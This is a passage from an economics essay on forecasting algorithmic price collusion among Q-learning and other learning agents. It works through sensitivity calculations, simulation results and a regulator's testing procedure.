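All of these results come from simulations. Colliard and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms already set prices in 42% of trades in a sample of stocks and 60% in a sample of currencies, but until recently such algorithms followed fixed rules. Colliard and colleagues also cite a study of Canadian stocks, in which trading conditions kept improving as more high-frequency market makers entered. This finding fits their simulations better than it fits the standard model, in which conditions stop improving once there are two market makers. But it doesn't show that the firms' software was learning or making the same errors as the simulated algorithms.

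Learning from scratch in a live market would take too long. The speculators simulated by Dou and colleagues needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period per second, around the clock, that would take from about eight months to 1,600 years. Firms would have to train their agents in simulated markets first, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do.

Agents trained in advance may be more likely to earn high profits through learning errors than through punishment. Q-learning sellers that had learned to collude with one partner lost most of their extra profit when paired with another, and trading agents that rely on punishment might lose theirs in the same way. But an agent that has wrongly learned to avoid large orders would trade cautiously against any rival. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), agents trained on similar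 data or built on the same model may also share their errors, so separate firms could all trade too cautiously without coordinating.

Trading records alone, like the German petrol prices, would not show which mechanism was at work. Tran and Yu suggest either testing copies of deployed agents in a replica of the agents' market or comparing deliberate deviations across similar live markets.

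## Applying the refinement to a pricing duopoly run by learning agents

Canen and Song designed the locally robust refinement for markets in general, and no published study seems to have applied it to learning agents. The calculations in this section are therefore new illustrations, although some use data from the studies named.

In this example, the prisoner's dilemma from the first section is a market with two prices. Cooperating means charging the high price and defecting means charging the low one. Each seller earns 3 per round if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. In each training run, two new agents learn until they settle, and the selection rule G is the share of runs that end in collusion.

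### When the analyst knows the payoffs

Suppose the analyst knows that the discount factor δ is 0.9 and lists two equilibria, permanent competition and collusion under the threat of permanent competition. Average profit is 2.8 if 90% of runs end in collusion and 2.6 if 80% do, a difference of 0.2. By Canen and Song's measure, the distance between these two selection rules is also 0.2, so the sensitivity S is 1. Their theorem also gives 1, because the standard deviation of two equally weighted profits is half the gap between them.

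The refinement has no effect here because it selects among parameter values, and the analyst has only one. S shows how much an error in the collusive share would matter, but it gives no reason to expect a share of 90% instead of 10%.

### When the discount factor could be 0.3 or 0.9

Suppose the analyst sees two sellers competing and wants to forecast their profits after a software update that might change G. Their discount factor could be 0.3 or 0.9. The sellers can sustain collusion by threatening permanent competition only if their discount factor is at least 0.5.

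| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed equilibria | competition | competition and collusion |
| Consistent with the competition observed | yes | yes |
| Possible average profit after the update | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Sensitivity S | 0 | 1 |

The refinement keeps 0.3 and forecasts a profit of exactly 1. Kline and Tamer would keep both values and report a range from 1 to 3.

Competition is an equilibrium at both values, so the data do not favour 0.3 without an assumption about the old selection rule. If collusion and competition had been equally likely at 0.9, for example, seeing one competitive market would favour 0.3 by two to one, because competition is the only outcome on the list that can happen at 0.3. This calculation does not use S.

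In this market the refinement also tends to produce reassuring forecasts. Permanent competition is an equilibrium at every discount factor, so S can be zero only if every listed equilibrium yields the competitive profit. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the profit from collusion could be 2 or 3, S is 0.5 or 1 respectively, and the refinement again favors the reassuring forecast by keeping the lower profit, 2.

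A regulator may be able to avoid the problem by asking the developer of a Q-learning agent which discount factor they chose. Nobody can look up how patient a human manager is.

### What the error would cost a regulator

Suppose a regulator can review the update at a cost of 0.5 per round, and a review always prevents collusion. Collusion raises the sellers' joint profit by 4 per round. If buyers purchase the same amount at either price, they lose 4. Let r be the probability that the discount factor is 0.9, and q the probability that sellers with that discount factor collude after the update. The review is worthwhile if

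$$4rq > 0.5.$$

If r and q are both one half, the expected loss without a review is 1 per round, twice the cost of the review. A regulator who relied on the refined forecast would set r to zero and never review anything. A larger profit from collusion would not change this, because it increases S at 0.9 and so strengthens the case for discarding that value.

The regulator can still have good reason not to review. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel found in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. If q is therefore only 0.1 and r is one half, the expected loss is 0.2 and the review costs more than it saves. This conclusion rests on evidence about how the agents learn, so the regulator can revise it if software that learns faster appears.

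A stable forecast is useful when S is low at every admissible parameter value, because the regulator can then concentrate on measuring costs and demand without knowing the selection rule. Low sensitivity can also be a sensible policy aim. A regulator who could require pricing software to use a discount factor of 0.3 would have a reason to do so, because the rule would remove an equilibrium that harms buyers. The regulator can't remove that equilibrium just by assuming that sellers already use 0.3.

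### How many equilibria to list

At a discount factor of 0.9, sellers can sustain the high price by punishing a price cut for two rounds, for three rounds or forever. All three schemes yield a profit of 3. If the analyst lists them separately alongside competition, the four profits are 3, 3, 3 and 1, and S² falls from 1 to 0.75. With n collusive equilibria and one competitive equilibrium,

$$S^2 = \frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}.$$

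Nine collusive equilibria would reduce S² to 0.36. The market has not changed, and the best and worst outcomes are the same as before.

The strategies an analyst lists can affect which parameter values survive the refinement. Suppose the discount factor could be 0.55 or 0.9, and the analyst lists competition, permanent punishment and two-round punishment. Two-round punishment is an equilibrium only at 0.9, because it needs a discount factor of at least about 0.62. S² is 1 at 0.55 and 0.89 at 0.9, so the refinement would keep 0.9 and drop 0.55, even though sellers can collude or compete at both values and would earn the same profits at 0.55 as at 0.9.

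Leaving an equilibrium out can matter even more. The forecast of certain competition at 0.3 holds only if the analyst ignores the possibility that sellers take turns undercutting each other. Each would then earn 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5. A seller whose turn it is to earn nothing could get 1 by charging the low price too, but would then face permanent competition. It prefers to wait its turn if

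$$\frac{5\delta}{1+\delta} \ge 1, \quad\text{that is, when } \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Taking turns is therefore an equilibrium at 0.3. Once the analyst adds it to the list, S is 0.75 at 0.3 and 0.85 at 0.9. The refinement still keeps 0.3, but the forecast is now anything from 1 to 2.5. Learning agents sometimes behave in a similar way. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* reports simulations in which one agent often cooperated while the other defected, and the two agents shared these roles about equally.

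Pricing games with more than two prices have far more equilibria. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) reduced the market of Calvano and colleagues to three prices: the competitive price, the monopoly price and the midpoint between them. With one period of memory, the game has 101 different equilibria across discount factors, but they lead mainly to three outcomes.

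| Main outcome | Profit gain | Number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 0% | 28 |
| Middle price | 70% | 48 |
| Monopoly price | 100% | 25 |

These equilibria do not all exist at the same discount factor, but they show how much the weighting matters. S² for the profit gain is 0.144 with equal weight on each equilibrium and 0.176 with equal weight on each outcome. The labels are also debatable, because 27 of the 28 competitive equilibria contain a high price that the sellers would keep if they started there. In these 27, the sellers permanently punish any departure from that price, so they end up competing from most other starting prices.

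An analyst could avoid double counting by grouping equilibria that yield the same profit. That would fix the example with three punishment schemes, but it would not settle how to treat equilibria whose outcome depends on the starting prices.

### A software update can change the selection rule a lot

Siegieda (2026), in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, shows how far a single design choice, what one seller remembers, can move the distribution of outcomes. Two Q-learning sellers took turns setting one of seven prices between 0 and 1, with a monopoly price of 1/2. One seller always remembered its rival's last price. Depending on the version, the other remembered its rival's last price, both sellers' last prices, or nothing. Siegieda ran each version 1,000 times.

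| Where the run ended | Same memory | Second seller has no memory | Second seller remembers two prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1/6 | 0% | 74.2% | 0% |
| Both charge 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Both charge 1/2 | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Both charge 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Prices cycle | 29.5% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Average profit per seller | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.117 |

Average profit in the most competitive equilibrium is about 0.061, and the monopoly profit is 0.125. In the first version, the average price was about 0.42, which is not one of the seven prices the sellers could charge.

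If we treat the five rows of outcomes as the list and use the profit typical of each, S is about 0.019. Shifting 10% of runs from one outcome to another moves the rule by 0.32 on Canen and Song's measure. Removing the second seller's memory moved it by 1.9, six times as far. For a move of that size, S limits the change in average profit to just under 0.04, and the actual fall was 0.028.

The formula holds for large changes as well as small ones, but nobody knew the distance until Siegieda ran the simulations. Removing a seller's memory also removes some of its possible strategies, so it changes more than the choice among equilibria. Real software updates will often have the same effect.

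### Agents that settle outside the list

S measures only differences among the listed equilibria, so it misses outcomes like the lasting high prices of the memoryless sellers discussed earlier. If such sellers sold in the two-price market, they could earn 3 for a very long time even with a true discount factor of 0.3 and an S of zero. The refinement would then produce the wrong forecast despite selecting the correct parameter value.

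Eschenbaum and Meylahn also trained Q-learning sellers with 15 prices and one period of memory. The average profit gain was 20% at a discount factor of 0.3 and 57% at 0.9, so a forecast of full competition would have been too low by 20 and 57 percentage points. That market differs from the two-price example, so these errors are only a rough guide.

Agents can also earn less than they would at competitive prices. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found this in some pairs of Q-learning sellers that had trained separately and were no longer learning. A prediction covering the whole range from competitive to monopoly profit would have missed this outcome.

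### Predicting cooperation from the stability of learning

*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* is the closest published attempt to predict learning agents' behaviour from robustness. It disturbs the agents' behaviour instead of the selection rule. Two agents with one round of memory play the prisoner's dilemma and never stop exploring, so the outcome to predict is how often they cooperate.

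The researchers compare two equilibrium strategies. One is to defect always. The other, called win-stay, lose-shift, is the one-round punishment rule described earlier, under which players cooperate only if their last moves matched. For each strategy, they find the situation in which an agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting are closest together, because exploration is most likely to reverse their order there. They predict that cooperative strategies will dominate if this smallest gap is larger under win-stay, lose-shift. Let T be the payoff to a lone defector, R to mutual cooperation, P to mutual defection and L to a lone cooperator. The discount factor must then exceed

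$$\frac{2(T+P-R-L)}{(1-\epsilon)\,[\,2(R-P)+\epsilon(P+L-R-T)\,]}.$$

For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used here, this threshold is 1.5 when exploration is very rare and about 2 when ε is 0.1. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so agents that keep exploring should mostly defect, even at 0.9, where collusion under the threat of permanent defection is an equilibrium. For these agents, the refined forecast of competition may be right even if the selected discount factor is wrong.

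If the payoff from mutual cooperation were 4 instead of 3, the threshold at ε = 0.1 would fall to about 0.85, and agents with a discount factor of 0.9 should no longer mostly defect. S would also rise from 1 to 1.5. The change would therefore further strengthen the case for discarding 0.9 under the refinement, while making high prices more likely.

The researchers tested their threshold on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings, running each for 200 million rounds from ten starting points. They scored the predictions with a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5. The threshold scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up most rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. Agents near or above the threshold often spent time in rounds where only one of them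 defected.

These results cover discount factors up to 0.85, and learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1. At lower rates, the agents' behaviour often still depended on their starting estimates after 200 million rounds. Most pricing studies phase out exploration, so the threshold may not apply to them.

For one learning method, theory can also supply the rule that selects the equilibrium. Meylahn (2024) studied decentralized Q-learning, a variant of Q-learning that provably converges in the prisoner's dilemma with one round of memory. The analysis identifies which starting points lead to each equilibrium, so an analyst can calculate how likely collusion is. *Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) applies these tools to two simple pricing markets. No comparable theory exists for the other learning agents that firms might use.

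### Estimating the selection rule and testing the forecast

For most software, the practical alternative is to estimate G by simulation. The procedure could have four steps.

1. Train agents with many combinations of algorithm, settings and partner, using many random seeds for each combination.
2. Sort the runs by what the agents ended up doing, whether or not it was an equilibrium, and record the share of runs in each category.
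3. Report the forecast for each combination, the sensitivity S across the observed outcomes, and the full range of forecasts.
4. Set some combinations aside, forecast their results from the others, and compare the forecasts with what happened.

The categories in the second step need to be broad enough to cover unexpected outcomes, such as the price cycles in Siegieda's simulations or the separately trained pairs that earned less than they would have at competitive prices.

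The first step should include partners because collusion often breaks down when sellers meet new ones, as in the re-matching tests described earlier. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's version of these tests, the average profit gain fell from 65% to 14%. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) criticises earlier research for reporting results only from the agents' training environment.

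Nobody can test every combination, so it helps to know which ones firms would choose. Luo and colleagues grouped trained sellers by how well they cooperated with their training partner and how well they did against an opponent that exploited them as much as possible. They combined each group with faster or slower further learning, simulated the pairings, and looked for combinations that neither firm would want to switch from. When the two firms had equal costs, every type of software tested, including Q-learning and language models, had at least one such combination that led to collusion. For Q-learning, unequal costs or a shorter period of interaction made collusion much less likely.

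Siegieda's results show why the fourth step should set aside whole combinations instead of a few random runs. With 1,000 runs, the estimated share that reached the monopoly price is accurate to within about three percentage points. We could instead predict that share for each memory set-up by averaging the shares for the other two.

| Second seller's memory | Predicted share | Actual share | Error, in points |
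|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last price | 29.8% | 25.2% | 4.6 |
| None | 38.2% | 8.4% | 29.8 |
| Two prices | 16.8% | 51.2% | 34.4 |

The average error is 23 points. Testing more set-ups might reduce it, but more runs of the same three would hardly do so. Three set-ups are too few for a serious test, but they do show that a precise estimate of G for one program can be a poor forecast for another.

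*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) shows how to turn such errors into a forecast interval. The interval covers the error in a new setting with a probability that the analyst chooses, provided that the old and new settings are independent draws from the same population. In the paper's application to how people value lotteries, economic models predicted better than flexible machine-learning methods in new settings, though worse within a setting. A purely statistical forecast of G is therefore worth comparing with one based on learning theory, such as the stability threshold.

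The assumption about independent draws is hard to defend for pricing software. Firms adopt an update because they expect it to raise profits, so new programs may collude more often than a random selection of old ones. A regulator with access to the update could test it directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose querying a frozen copy of each seller's program for the price it would charge after every possible combination of past prices. With two sellers, 15 prices and one period of memory, this takes 225 queries per program. With three periods of memory, it takes about 11 million. Testing a frozen copy also cannot reveal what the program will learn later.
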